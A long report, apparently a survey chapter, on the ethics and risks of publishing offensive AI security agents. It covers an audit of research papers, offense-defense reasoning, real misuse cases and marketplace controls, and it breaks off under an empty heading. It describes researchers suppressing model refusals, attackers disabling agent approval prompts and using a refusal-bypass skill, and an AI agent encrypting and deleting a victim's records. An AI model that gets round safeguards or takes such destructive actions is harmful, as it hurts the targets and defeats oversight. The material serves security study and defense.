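Authors most often justified their work by citing a shortage of penetration testers or a wish to make security testing more widely available. These reasons appeared in 72 percent of papers, and the university group gives them too. Only 31 percent of papers listed attackers among the people the work might affect, though it is difficult to weigh the harms of publishing an attack tool without considering who would misuse it.

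### Recognizing the risk without reducing it

Happe and Cito counted three kinds of concrete countermeasure: reporting a vulnerability or safeguard bypass, withholding or restricting the agent for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Eight papers included at least one. Of the 31 papers that recognized dual-use risk, 24 reported no concrete countermeasure, and 15 of those gave no general security advice either.

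The size of the gap depends partly on what counts as a countermeasure. Including general advice raises the share of papers with a countermeasure from 15 to 33 percent. There is a good argument for including it, because most of these agents used known attacks, which ordinary security measures can stop. For example, the best defense against a login-testing skill is a properly built login page, whether the attacker is a person or an AI model.

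Happe and Cito also made the most generous assumptions they could, that everyone who didn't mention availability had kept the code private to prevent misuse, and that everyone who protected the experiment had also recognized the dual-use risk. Under those assumptions, 96 percent of papers recognized the risk and 70 percent did something about it. The gap is much smaller, but the assumptions are hard to believe because researchers often don't release code for ordinary reasons, such as not having had time to tidy it up.

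Authors took much more care with their own experiments. They ran agents in isolated environments, required a person to confirm actions, or instructed the agent to stay within a set of targets. A third of the papers described at least two such measures. These measures keep an agent from damaging the university's network or accessing someone else's system during a test, but an attacker can run a copy without them.

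Some of these practices have become ordinary, including bypassing a model's safeguards. Happe and Cito used two early papers for their citation search, one of them their own, and both had suppressed a model's refusals. A further 6 percent of the 54 papers avoided refusals by choosing a model with weaker safeguards.

### Authors who release more also discuss misuse more

Half of the papers released code or offensive prompts that an attacker could use directly. Of these, 70 percent acknowledged dual-use risk, compared with 44 percent of the rest. They were also more likely to include a countermeasure (41 percent versus 26 percent, counting general advice).

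Of the 27 papers that released nothing, 23 didn't mention availability, and only four said the agent was withheld or restricted for security. The comparison is therefore mostly between authors who published something and authors who didn't mention availability, so it doesn't show that cautious authors ignore the risk. People who publish an attack tool may feel a greater need to justify themselves, or may belong to research groups more used to discussing both release and ethics.

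Where a paper appeared may also matter. Papers that Happe and Cito found only as preprints discussed ethics about one and a half times as often as those in Scopus, and 68 percent of them released something, compared with 40 percent. The samples are small and the differences were not statistically significant, but the audit found no evidence that peer review had improved ethics reporting.

### What the audit can't establish

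Happe and Cito examined only what authors wrote in their papers, so the true share of authors who took precautions could be higher than 15 percent. A researcher may have warned a model provider by email without mentioning it in the paper, or kept an agent private for safety without explaining why. But other researchers can't learn from unreported precautions, and reviewers can't assess them.

Happe did the main scoring and discussed difficult cases with Cito. They then had two AI models score the papers with the same written instructions, and reviewed every disagreement. This should have caught many slips, though a second person scoring independently would have been a stronger check. They also had to judge their own work, because they co-wrote five of the 54 papers.

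Most of the papers appeared before the 2026 rules, so the audit can't show whether anyone broke the rules or whether they work. It does provide a baseline, and repeating it in a few years would show whether the share of papers with a concrete countermeasure has risen.

### A checklist for offensive agents

Happe and Cito turned the conference rules into a checklist for authors and added some items of their own. Every paper on an offensive agent should:

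- have a separate ethics section that identifies several stakeholders and how the work affects them;
- weigh the benefits against the harms, and explain why the authors continued the research and published it;
- reduce each harm or list it as unresolved, including harms that could occur after someone else runs the agent;
- describe specific ways in which attackers could misuse the agent;
- explain how better models could change the assessment;
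- advise defenders on how to protect themselves against the agent.

Authors should involve an ethics board if their research includes people or other organizations' systems, even if those people or organizations consent. The same applies if the agent reaches its target over the public internet, because an accident could affect somebody who never agreed to the test. If authors discover vulnerabilities or bypass a model's safeguards, they should tell the vendor or the model provider.

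The checklist is short enough to use, and it covers misuse after publication, which many of the papers ignored. Surprisingly, it has no separate item for whether authors release their agents and under what conditions, even though the audit scored this. Authors could discuss release under the items on unresolved harms or reasons for publishing, but they could also complete the checklist without considering any alternative to posting the full code.

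### Will the new rules close the gap?

Happe and Cito predict that most of the new rules won't change what authors do, because authors can satisfy them by describing the harm. An agent tested in an isolated laboratory without human participants usually needs no ethics review, and one that uses known attacks has no vulnerabilities to disclose. For an agent that meets both conditions, the written analysis is usually the only requirement left. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask explicitly about release conditions and advice for defenders, and to focus on which concrete steps prevent misuse and what harm the authors accept.

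The university group could well meet the 2026 USENIX Security rules without changing the files it releases. It could write an honest one-page analysis that names small organizations, shop owners and attackers, admits that anyone can delete the permission check, and concludes that the benefits outweigh the risks.

The prediction is plausible, but it may underestimate the value of having to write the page. Authors who must defend a decision to publish might notice an easy improvement, such as adding advice for site owners, and reviewers who disagree with the decision can reject the paper. USENIX Security's 2026 rules required authors to list unresolved harms and justify publication, which gave reviewers more information than most conferences' rules do. Now that the appendix is optional, many authors may skip it, and there may never be a good test of whether it changed what they released.

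Better rules at these six conferences would affect only a small part of the field. Happe and Cito list just two of the 54 papers as having appeared at any of them, one at USENIX Security in 2024 and one at AsiaCCS in 2025. The others appeared elsewhere or only as preprints. An author whose paper is rejected can still post it online with the code.

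## Does open release help attackers more than defenders?

Open release helps attackers more when they couldn't easily have built the component themselves and defenders can't quickly fix the weaknesses it finds. To judge a particular release, an author has to weigh its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it, against the attacks it would help defenders prevent. Attackers have used openly released agents in real break-ins, but investigators have rarely been able to show that an attack depended on one.

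### What publication gives each side

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain little from research they would have worked out alone or learned from other attackers anyway. They also gain little from research they can't apply. Criminals may never read an academic paper, and if they do, they may still need money and expertise to turn it into something that works. At the other extreme, some publications contain everything an attacker needs.

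The people who gain most are skilled enough to use the research but not to have produced it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". A professional criminal group is probably above this range for the university's login-testing skill, because it already has password-guessing tools. A ready-made component extends the range to less skilled people, since a beginner who could never turn a paper into a program may be able to install a folder.

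Defenders, too, benefit only from information they didn't already have. A warning about a hidden flaw can help them, but a warning that criminals guess passwords would not. The warning must also lead to a defense. Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many more people would work on one after publication, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it would be to get people to adopt it. Adoption is easier when a company can protect every user by changing its website's code than when each building's owner has to install a better door lock.

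Software flaws do well on these tests. Developers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Mechanical locks do worse. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility. Nuclear engineering does worse still, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better protection against a nuclear blast.

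### Why software's disclosure rules may not suit AI

When OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019, it described the delay as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model to show that withholding it was futile, and one of them pointed out that researchers in software security often delay publication by only about a month. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced the fake news generator Grover, argued that attackers could build their own version anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat.

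Shevlane and Dafoe warn that these arguments depend on facts about software. Publishing a software flaw helps defenders because they can patch it, but much AI misuse exploits social habits that nobody can patch. In one case, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. People rely on voices to recognize each other and would find it hard to stop. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but someone would have to monitor private calls, pay for the computing and deal with false alarms.

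They tentatively conclude that publication makes people less secure in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They deliberately leave out scientific progress, economic benefits and public scrutiny of laboratories, so publishing could still be worthwhile overall even when it reduces security.

The warning applies less clearly to offensive agents than to fake voices, because agents attack software, and developers can patch many of the flaws they find. But agents can also exploit weak passwords and careless settings, which are closer to social habits, and Shevlane and Dafoe mention how hard it is to get people to choose safe passwords. Defenders of software also seem to be in a weaker position than they were in 2020, because AI now finds flaws faster than maintainers can patch them.

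### A worked example

A simple version of the comparison needs only two calculations:

- **Extra break-ins** = attempts on other people's sites × (success rate with the skill − success rate without it)
- **Prevented break-ins** = weaknesses that owners fix because of the release × the chance that each would have led to a break-in

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that in the year after the university group releases its login-testing skill, attackers use it on 1,000 sites and break into 5 percent of them, or 50. With their old tools, they would have broken into 3 percent, or 30, so the skill adds 20 break-ins. Small organizations use it to fix 200 weaknesses they would otherwise have missed. Each weakness had a 15 percent chance of leading to a break-in that year, so the release prevents 30 break-ins, for a net reduction of ten.

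| Invented numbers | Original case | Equivalent tool already public | Better model, owners don't retest | Better model helps everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Success rate with the skill | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Success rate without it | 3% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| **Extra break-ins** | **20** | **0** | **70** | **40** |
| Weaknesses fixed because of the release | 200 | 40 | 200 | 400 |
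| Chance that each would have led to a break-in | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| **Prevented break-ins** | **30** | **6** | **30** | **60** |
| Overall change | 10 fewer | 6 fewer | 40 more | 20 fewer |

#### If an equivalent tool is already public

If attackers can already download an equally good tool, releasing the skill causes no additional break-ins. It also prevents fewer break-ins than it would if no such tool existed, because most site owners could have used the existing one. An author who argues that attackers already have such tools should also acknowledge that the release helps defenders less.

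Developers of offensive agents can often make this argument. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) studied the most popular open-source agents of this kind, of which there were already twelve.

Shevlane and Dafoe would not accept the existence of an equivalent tool as a reason to publish. They reject the arguments that another group will soon publish the same research and that earlier publications make a new one a small addition. In their view, researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, ten groups with equally dangerous agents could each cite the other nine as a reason to publish, and all ten groups would release their agents.

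Their rule is convincing when someone else has only planned an equivalent tool, or when many small improvements add up to a large one. It seems too strict when an equivalent tool has been public for years, because withholding the new one wouldn't make the old one unavailable.

#### If the next model doubles the success rate

A new model could double a skill's success rate without any change to the skill's files. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) explains that a skill only describes how to reach a goal, so a different model can take different actions when using the same skill.

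Suppose the attackers' old tools don't use AI, so their success rate without the skill stays at 3 percent. The owners tested their sites only when the skill came out, so the number of fixes stays at 200. The release now causes 70 extra break-ins and prevents 30.

But the new model might also improve the other tools that attackers use, and owners who retest might find twice as many weaknesses. Under those assumptions, the release prevents 20 more break-ins than it causes. So the same model can make the release look harmful or beneficial, depending largely on whether defenders keep using the skill.

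The original result is fragile too. If attackers would have succeeded on only 2 percent of sites without the skill, release would cause as many break-ins as it prevented. The group can't measure this rate before release and would have trouble measuring it afterward. The calculation also treats a break-in prevented at one shop as canceling out a break-in at another, which the second shop's owner might not accept. The calculation is mainly useful for showing which guesses the decision depends on.

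### Cybench and the case for openness

*Cybench* is a public test of AI agents' hacking ability. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) collected 40 exercises from four competitions in which teams break into practice systems to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They built an agent to attempt the exercises, tested it with eight models, and released all their code and data. They also recorded how long the fastest human team took on each exercise, so readers can judge its difficulty.

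They argued for openness mainly because other people should be able to run the tests. OpenAI and Britain's AI Safety Institute were already using similar competitions to assess models, but had not released their exercises, so "other parties cannot readily run evaluations". Without a public test, governments and outside researchers must rely largely on a company's own account of how well its model can hack.

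A public test also saves later researchers from building their own from scratch. *HackWorld* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen. It takes 8 of its 36 exercises from Cybench and the rest from two other public collections, chosen partly because other people could reproduce and check the results. No model solved more than 12 percent of the exercises, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than two newer Claude models. A surprising result like this is much more useful when other researchers can repeat the test.

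Studying attack tools can also lead to defenses. Pasquini and colleagues used what they learned about manipulating offensive agents to build BlackSea, an open-source system that protects a computer by deceiving the agents that attack it.

These benefits come mostly from the exercises and the findings. The exercises are competition puzzles, which give an attacker some practice material but no access to anyone's website, whereas an agent is closer to a usable tool. Cybench's agent was a fairly simple loop around a model, based on existing work, so releasing it added little to what attackers could build. That reasoning is weaker for an agent designed to be as effective as possible.

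### What has changed since 2024

In 2024, one reason not to worry about releasing AI agents was that they were weak. Without hints, the best agents tested on Cybench solved only exercises that the fastest human team had finished within 11 minutes. The hardest exercise had taken people almost 25 hours.

Agents are now much stronger. Happe and colleagues write that prototypes matched junior penetration testers in 2025, then improved markedly with the models that appeared around that November. In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. XBOW, a commercial penetration-testing agent, had reported success rates of up to 85 percent on its own benchmark.

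Researchers who build offensive agents have often written that their prototypes were too weak for real attacks, but Happe and colleagues think recent models have weakened this argument. Researchers who still make it should test their agents with current models. Stronger models also make public tests more valuable, because people have more reason to learn what agents can do.

### What the misuse reports establish

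Reports about AI-assisted attacks often mention open-source software, but its role differs from case to case.

| Case | Openly released component | Harm reported | Did the component make the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | Villager, an offensive agent | No known victim | No known attack to judge |
| HexStrike AI | HexStrike AI, an offensive framework | Criminals discussed using it | Unknown |
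| JadePuffer | Attacker's agent not identified | Records encrypted and databases deleted | Unknown |
| Thailand's finance ministry | Hermes, a general-purpose agent | Several systems compromised | It probably saved labor |
| Campaign found by Unit 42 | Hermes and public exploit code | Data stolen from three organizations | The agent compromised nothing |

#### Villager and HexStrike AI

Villager is an AI penetration-testing agent from Cyberspike, a group based in China. Cyberspike published it in July 2025 on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main registry for Python software. Regalado and Rousseau (2025), in *Cyberspike Villager*, counted 10,030 downloads in its first two months. They published their research through Straiker, which sells security for AI agents.

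Regalado and Rousseau warned that criminals could adopt Villager but named no victim. They described it as "in active use on VirusTotal", but VirusTotal is a service where people upload suspicious files for scanning, so a copy there shows only that somebody had the file.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that criminals might repurpose the tool. The headline of ITPro's *This DeepSeek-powered pen testing tool could be a Cobalt Strike successor* went further and attributed the 10,000 downloads to hackers, although nobody had established who downloaded it. A download count does not measure attacks, and it can include repeated installations, automated copying, and downloads by researchers examining the tool.

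HexStrike AI is an open-source framework that connects language models to security tools. In September 2025, the security company Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were discussing its use against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix NetScaler, a networking product. Forum posts are better evidence of criminal interest than a download count, but they can describe attacks that never happened or that didn't need the tool.

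#### JadePuffer

In July 2026, the security company Sysdig described what it considers the first documented ransomware operation that an AI model ran from start to finish. According to *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), the attacker got in through a known flaw in Langflow, an open-source program for building AI applications, then attacked a separate production server. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals. It never saved the encryption key, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records even by paying.

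Sysdig has good evidence that an AI model was in control. The attack code contained written explanations of its choices, and after one failed login, the attacker sent a correct fix within 31 seconds. But Sysdig could see only the commands that reached the victims, not the attacker's setup, so nobody knows whether the agent was an open-source program, a modified copy of one, or something private. Langflow was the software the attacker broke into, so its involvement isn't evidence that releasing agents openly helps criminals.

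According to Clark, none of the techniques were new or sophisticated. One flaw dated from 2021, and the attacker also used a default security key that had been public since 2020. This suggests that AI replaced the attacker's labor and perhaps some skill, but didn't provide any secret knowledge.

WatchGuard's *Ransomware Tracker (Entry #356)* says most of what people know about the case comes from Sysdig. In a follow-up report on July 20, Sysdig described JadePuffer's return to the same Langflow server with ransomware designed to destroy trained AI models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*.

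#### Thailand's finance ministry

The evidence about the attackers' software is much better in the Thai case, because the attackers left their own server publicly accessible. Hunt.io and Diachenko recovered 585 files from it, including the agent's logs (*Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, 2026). The attackers used Hermes, an open-source agent from the AI company Nous Research, with its approval prompts turned off. The agent surveyed the ministry's systems, looked for ways to gain more control over them, and searched a directory that contained personnel records.

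The attackers therefore did use Hermes, but it's less clear that the intrusion depended on it. The investigators don't know how the attackers first got in. The server also held previously undocumented malware, stolen passwords, and programs written for the ministry's internal systems. Attackers with these resources could probably have explored the network themselves, though it would have taken more of their time.

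The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* reports that the ministry has not acknowledged the incident and that investigators found no sign of stolen data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1669* lists four reports about the case but attributes the findings to Hunt.io, so the extra reports add little independent confirmation.

Hermes is also a poor target for rules about offensive agents because it is a general-purpose assistant with more than 140,000 stars on GitHub, and restricting it would affect many ordinary users. CyberStrikeAI, which attackers used against targets in Japan, is a clearer example of the problem for publication norms because its developers built it for penetration testing.

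#### One attacker, with and without an agent

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a case that allows a rough comparison. A Chinese-speaking attacker carried out some attacks through Hermes and others by hand. Hermes accidentally made the attacker's files public, which exposed the whole operation.

In a May 2026 session, Hermes looked for vulnerable systems and downloaded public exploit code with little human involvement. It compromised nothing because the systems it tried didn't have the settings the exploits required. In the manual attacks, the same person stole data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

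The comparison isn't a fair test of the agent, since the manual attacks exploited different flaws in different targets. Unit 42 also thinks the agent failed only narrowly and that systems with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. Still, the case is a reason not to assume that an attack succeeded because the attacker had an AI agent.

The campaign also shows how an attacker can combine several open components. Hermes came with a skill for getting around models' refusals, and the attacker had added an open-source MCP server for finding systems on the internet. The attacker used DeepSeek's model through the company's own service. Unit 42 thinks the attacker probably chose DeepSeek because Western providers' controls were stricter. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused some requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was connected to the campaign.

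### Do published exploits and attack tools speed up attacks?

Researchers have measured the effects of disclosure better for ordinary software flaws than for AI agents. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraș, 2012) used records from 11 million computers to study flaws that attackers had exploited before the public knew about them. After disclosure, attacks on these flaws increased up to 100,000-fold. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure was associated with a greater risk of a first attack and with attacks that spread faster and reached more targets.

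Both studies suggest that publication speeds up attacks, at least at first. Neither isolates the effect of exploit code, because attackers could also have learned from a patch or a written description. The flaws that researchers choose to disclose fully may also differ from other flaws. And a count of attacks doesn't include those that defenders prevented because they knew about the flaw.

The recent cases show individual attackers using published material. In the campaign that Unit 42 found, Hermes searched GitHub for exploit code and chose one flaw partly because its exploit had many stars. In Thailand, the attackers gave Hermes a modified version of LinPEAS, a public script that looks for weaknesses. The modified script checked for Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, Linux flaws that had become public about two months earlier. Administrators could have used the same script to check whether their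 own systems needed patching.

People often cite Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that penetration testers use to imitate an intruder, as a warning about attack tools. It later became a favorite of cybercriminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Villager Pen Testing Tool Hits 11,000 PyPI Downloads*. Regalado and Rousseau see a realistic risk that the same will happen to Villager, an AI penetration testing tool.

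Cobalt Strike was never an open release, however. Its owner, Fortra, sells it to vetted customers, and criminals have mostly used pirated copies. In 2023, Microsoft linked such copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organizations in over 19 countries. Two years later, Fortra reported that the number of unauthorized copies in use had fallen by 80 percent after a campaign of legal action and takedowns.

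Selling a tool only to approved customers therefore doesn't keep it from criminals, but an owner who can take legal action against unauthorized copies may be able to limit the damage. Open-source developers usually can't do this for an agent they release, because the license permits copying. The figures still can't show how much harm Cobalt Strike added, since the same criminals might have used another tool instead.

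AsyncRAT, a program for controlling other people's computers, is a closer precedent for open release. After it appeared on GitHub in 2019, attackers adopted it and produced many variants. Regalado and Rousseau found that Cyberspike had built it into an earlier product. This is good evidence that attackers reuse published code, but it doesn't show how many attacks they would have carried out without AsyncRAT.

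### Who benefits first

Happe and colleagues expect offensive agents to favor attackers in the short term, though defenders may catch up later. The cURL project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, illustrates the burden on defenders. In the past, about 15 percent of the security reports it received were valid. In 2025, the rate fell to 5 percent as people sent in mistaken reports written by AI, and in early 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports. As AI improved, valid reports replaced the false ones, and the maintainers were spending several hours a day on them. They had also begun using AI tools themselves.

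Well-equipped defenders can already benefit a great deal from AI. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Claude Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. Anthropic had restricted access to that model, so the result shows what AI can do for defenders but doesn't show that they need open release. Small organizations are less likely to get such access, and a free component may be the only expert help they can afford. However, people looking for free help may install a malicious skill instead.

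The university group could help most by increasing the number of weaknesses that site owners repair. It could add plain repair instructions to the login-testing skill, since finding a problem doesn't help an owner who can't fix it. It could also work with companies that host thousands of small websites. These companies might be able to limit repeated login attempts on all their customers' sites, including those whose owners will never hear of the skill.

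## What rules do open marketplaces set, and how well do they work?

Open marketplaces mainly try to keep out components that would harm the people who install them, and they rely mostly on automated scans. They allow more leeway for openly labeled security tools, and whether a tool is accepted often depends on how its author describes it. Checks became stricter during 2026, but attackers still got malicious skills into registries, and scanners often flagged legitimate ones.

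### From the author's folder to the user's agent

Suppose the university group publishes its login-testing skill on ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. The registry can intervene at seven points:

1. The group signs in. An unofficial guide titled *ClawHub* explains that publishers need a GitHub account at least 14 days old. This slows down someone who opens a new account for every malicious skill, but it doesn't establish who anybody is.
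2. The group uploads the folder. ClawHub checks that the account may publish under the chosen owner's name and that the files and description are in order.
3. Automated security checks examine that exact release. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, users can't find or install it until it passes.
4. ClawHub adds two labels. One rates how much power the skill has, and the other advises users whether to install it, read the findings first, or stay away.
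5. A user installs a particular version and can "pin" it, so that the updater leaves it alone.
6. If someone reports a problem, ClawHub can hide or remove the listing, block downloads, or ban the account.
7. Somebody warns the people who have already installed the skill.

The last step, dealing with copies already installed, is the weakest. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes emailing publishers when the scanner blocks their releases, but doesn't mention notifying people who have already installed them. In *Security*, OpenClaw does promise a public notice if malicious content reaches users because ClawHub itself failed. By contrast, Microsoft's marketplace for its VS Code editor uninstalls a blocked extension from users' machines.

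ClawHub used to be less strict. When OpenClaw introduced VirusTotal scanning, it published each skill before scanning it, and suspicious skills stayed available with a warning. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the major community marketplaces as having no mandatory security review. That description no longer fits ClawHub, although an automated scan is much less thorough than a careful reading by a person.

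ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI ran from 2023 to 2024, are a precedent for stricter admission. Plugins went through automated and human checks before they appeared in the store. Each plugin also had to declare the operations it offered, and its code ran on its provider's servers. By contrast, as Li and colleagues point out, the skill format doesn't require authors to state what a skill needs, so neither a user nor a scanner can tell whether the limits on it are adequate. Users also tend to approve a skill only once, and it keeps its permissions from then on, so often no one looks at it again after installation.

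### Rules for openly labeled security tools

ClawHub has a category for security skills. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* allows defensive tools that are presented as being for authorized review, preserve evidence, and make clear where a human must approve an action. It bans tools whose main purpose is to bypass logins, take over accounts or abuse rate limits.

ClawHub's rule could allow or prohibit the login-testing skill, which checks whether a site accepts guessed passwords. That check is also the first step in taking over an account. ClawHub would probably accept the skill if the group describes it as an audit for site owners and keeps the permission check, but an attacker could publish the same scripts with the same description. The rule mostly governs how skills are presented. It still helps by keeping out listings that advertise crime and pushing honest authors to include confirmation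 steps.

According to the unofficial guide, everything on ClawHub carries the MIT-0 license, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the files without naming the author. If the group published there, it couldn't add a license term that forbids unauthorized testing.

Anthropic runs a directory of skills, plugins and MCP servers for Claude, and reviews submissions before and after listing them. The directory's policy bars software that helps anyone break Anthropic's usage policy or get around Claude's safeguards. That would rule out a skill like the one that came with Hermes for overcoming models' refusals. The policy also requires readable instructions and an accurate description of what the software does, and it bars instructions that Claude must fetch from elsewhere.

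The directory policy excludes software that transfers money, shows advertisements or generates images as its main service, but it has no separate rule for penetration-testing tools. Reviewers have to decide whether such a tool would "facilitate" a violation. Read literally, that word could cover almost any dual-use tool, so the decision depends largely on the reviewer.

#### GitHub's exploit policy

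GitHub, the code-hosting site where many agent components first appear, is more explicit in allowing attack tools. It wrote its current policy after a dispute in March 2021, when the security researcher Nguyen Jang posted proof-of-concept code for exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server. Microsoft had released patches about a week earlier, but attackers were breaking into the many servers whose owners hadn't installed them. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed the code within hours.

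Security researchers objected that they routinely published such code once a patch was out, and some suspected GitHub of protecting its parent company's product. Others thought the removal was sensible while so many servers were exposed. GitHub asked for comments on new rules that April and adopted them in June.

GitHub's 2021 rules explicitly permit dual-use security tools and research on vulnerabilities, malware and exploits, and GitHub presumes that authors mean well. The rules forbid using GitHub in direct support of an unlawful attack, for example by hosting files that an attack in progress downloads. In rare cases of widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict the content, usually by requiring people to sign in, and authors can appeal. GitHub encourages authors to label potentially harmful content and give a contact for security reports.

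This compromise works well for an exploit, because the danger falls as people install the patch. It offers less protection against a general offensive agent, because attackers can run their own copies and the exception for ongoing attacks would seldom apply.

#### Other registries

Other registries differ in what they check and when. PyPI, where Cyberspike published Villager, lets people publish packages without prior human review and removes malware when it learns of it. Hugging Face, best known for hosting models, scans uploaded files and marks those that look unsafe. The MCP Registry, which opened in preview in September 2025, lists MCP servers without storing their code. It checks that a publisher controls the account or web domain in the server's name, and leaves most scanning to the sites that host the code. OpenAI opened ChatGPT's app directory to outside developers in December 2025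 and reviews apps before listing them.

If one registry refuses an author, they can usually publish somewhere else. A strict registry protects its own users, but it does little to protect a shop from an attacker who downloaded a tool from another site.

### How many skills are bad?

A widely quoted figure of 76 malicious skills among 3,984 comes from *ToxicSkills*, a scan by the security company Snyk in early 2026. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) gives the result more exactly as 76 confirmed malicious payloads, or pieces of harmful content. That is about 2 percent of the sample, which came from two registries, and it isn't a rate for all skills or for today's registries.

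In February, another company, Koi Security, audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious, about six times Snyk's rate. Most of the malicious skills installed a program that steals passwords from Macs. Koi's count reached 824 two weeks later, and Li and colleagues reported at least 1,184 skills in what was probably the same campaign. One campaign can add hundreds of listings, so the rate depends heavily on whether researchers sample before or after a cleanup.

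Other studies count flaws rather than malicious skills. *Agent Skills in the Wild*, which ignores the intent of a skill's author, reported the highest rate. Researchers studying credential leakage looked for skills that could expose passwords or access keys.

| Study | Date | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | Early 2026 | 3,984 skills | Confirmed malicious payloads | 76, or about 2% |
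| Koi Security | February 2026 | 2,857 skills on ClawHub | Malicious skills | 341, or 12% |
| Credential-leakage study | 2026 | 17,022 skills | Skills that leak credentials | 520, or 3% |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | January 2026 | 42,447 skills | Skills with at least one vulnerability | 26% |

If an honest author's skill leaks credentials, it usually needs a private report and a corrected version, not removal. People whose credentials may have been exposed also need to know, because correcting the script doesn't undo the leak.

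Later in the year, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reported on 35,878 skills submitted for analysis. Because these weren't a random sample from a registry, they can reveal new kinds of attack but not the share of listings that are malicious. In November, Pogorelec's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) covered a count by the security company Acronis. Without the number of skills examined, we can't tell from such a count whether the problem is growing or shrinking.

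#### Copied skills

Attackers can clone an existing skill instead of writing a convincing one. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had done this and later added code that steals credentials. Zenity Labs, a security research group, found dozens of dangerous variants, and one family had 1.7 million downloads. Li and colleagues describe what seems to be the same campaign, which ran throughout July and stole cloud credentials and other keys from developers' computers before it was disrupted.

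As with Villager, the download count doesn't measure how many people were harmed. But even a small fraction of 1.7 million would be a lot of people, and the machines involved often hold keys to a company's other systems.

A registry can't solve this by banning copies, because many are honest forks and the MIT-0 license permits them. ClawHub instead bans impersonating the original author. It also stops publishers from tagging skills with words such as "official" or "verified", and requires a plugin with an organization's name in its title to come from that organization's account. These rules help users who check the owner before installing, but they help less when an agent picks the skill or the user has never heard of the original author.

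### The AIR test

In June 2026, the security firm AIR tested the checks on real users. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR created a skill presented as a landing page builder, got it into a popular marketplace, and advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. Every scanner that AIR tried rated the skill safe, but this approval did not cover later changes. AIR then used the skill only to collect each user's email address. It reported reaching about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts.

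The 26,000 figure comes from AIR alone. The firm was launching a managed skill marketplace at the time, so it had a commercial reason to make existing ones look unsafe. The finding that scanners can miss a dangerous skill is better supported, because another security company, Trail of Bits, had also got past ClawHub's detector and several other scanners three weeks earlier.

The test is more informative about users than about scanners. Laboratory work could have shown that a scanner misses things, but not that office workers would install and use an advertised skill. However, the test covered only one skill, promoted with a paid advertisement, and most malicious skills may spread much less.

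#### Did it meet research norms?

AIR ran this experiment on people who hadn't agreed to take part. They thought they were installing a design tool, and they gave AIR their email addresses without knowing it. This conflicts with the Menlo Report's principle of respect for persons, even if nobody suffered tangible damage. AIR also deceived the marketplace's maintainers, who accepted the skill in good faith.

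The best defense of the test is that asking for consent would have ruined it, because people who know that a skill is part of a security study will look at it more carefully. The harm to each person was small, and the result could lead registries to protect many more people. Research ethics allows deception on these grounds, but usually requires an independent review beforehand, collection of only the personal data the study needs, and an explanation to the participants afterward.

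AIR could have met the data condition more easily by counting the agents without collecting anyone's address. It may have wanted the addresses to tell corporate accounts from personal ones, but it could have recorded only the type of each account. The addresses did at least let the firm tell people afterward what had happened.

A similar dispute arose in 2021 over the Linux kernel. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent its developers deliberately flawed changes to see whether reviewers would catch them. The developers temporarily stopped accepting contributions from the university, and the researchers withdrew a paper that IEEE S&P had already accepted. The researchers said they had kept the flaws out of the finished software, but they had still wasted volunteers' time and damaged the volunteers' trust.

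Under the rules of the leading security conferences, the AIR test would probably need a much stronger justification than its usefulness. AIR published its findings itself, so it didn't have to satisfy any conference's reviewers. A better design would test employees at several companies that had agreed to take part, much as companies already send their staff fake phishing emails. This would lose some realism, but the employers could approve the risks and explain the test afterward.

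### False alarms

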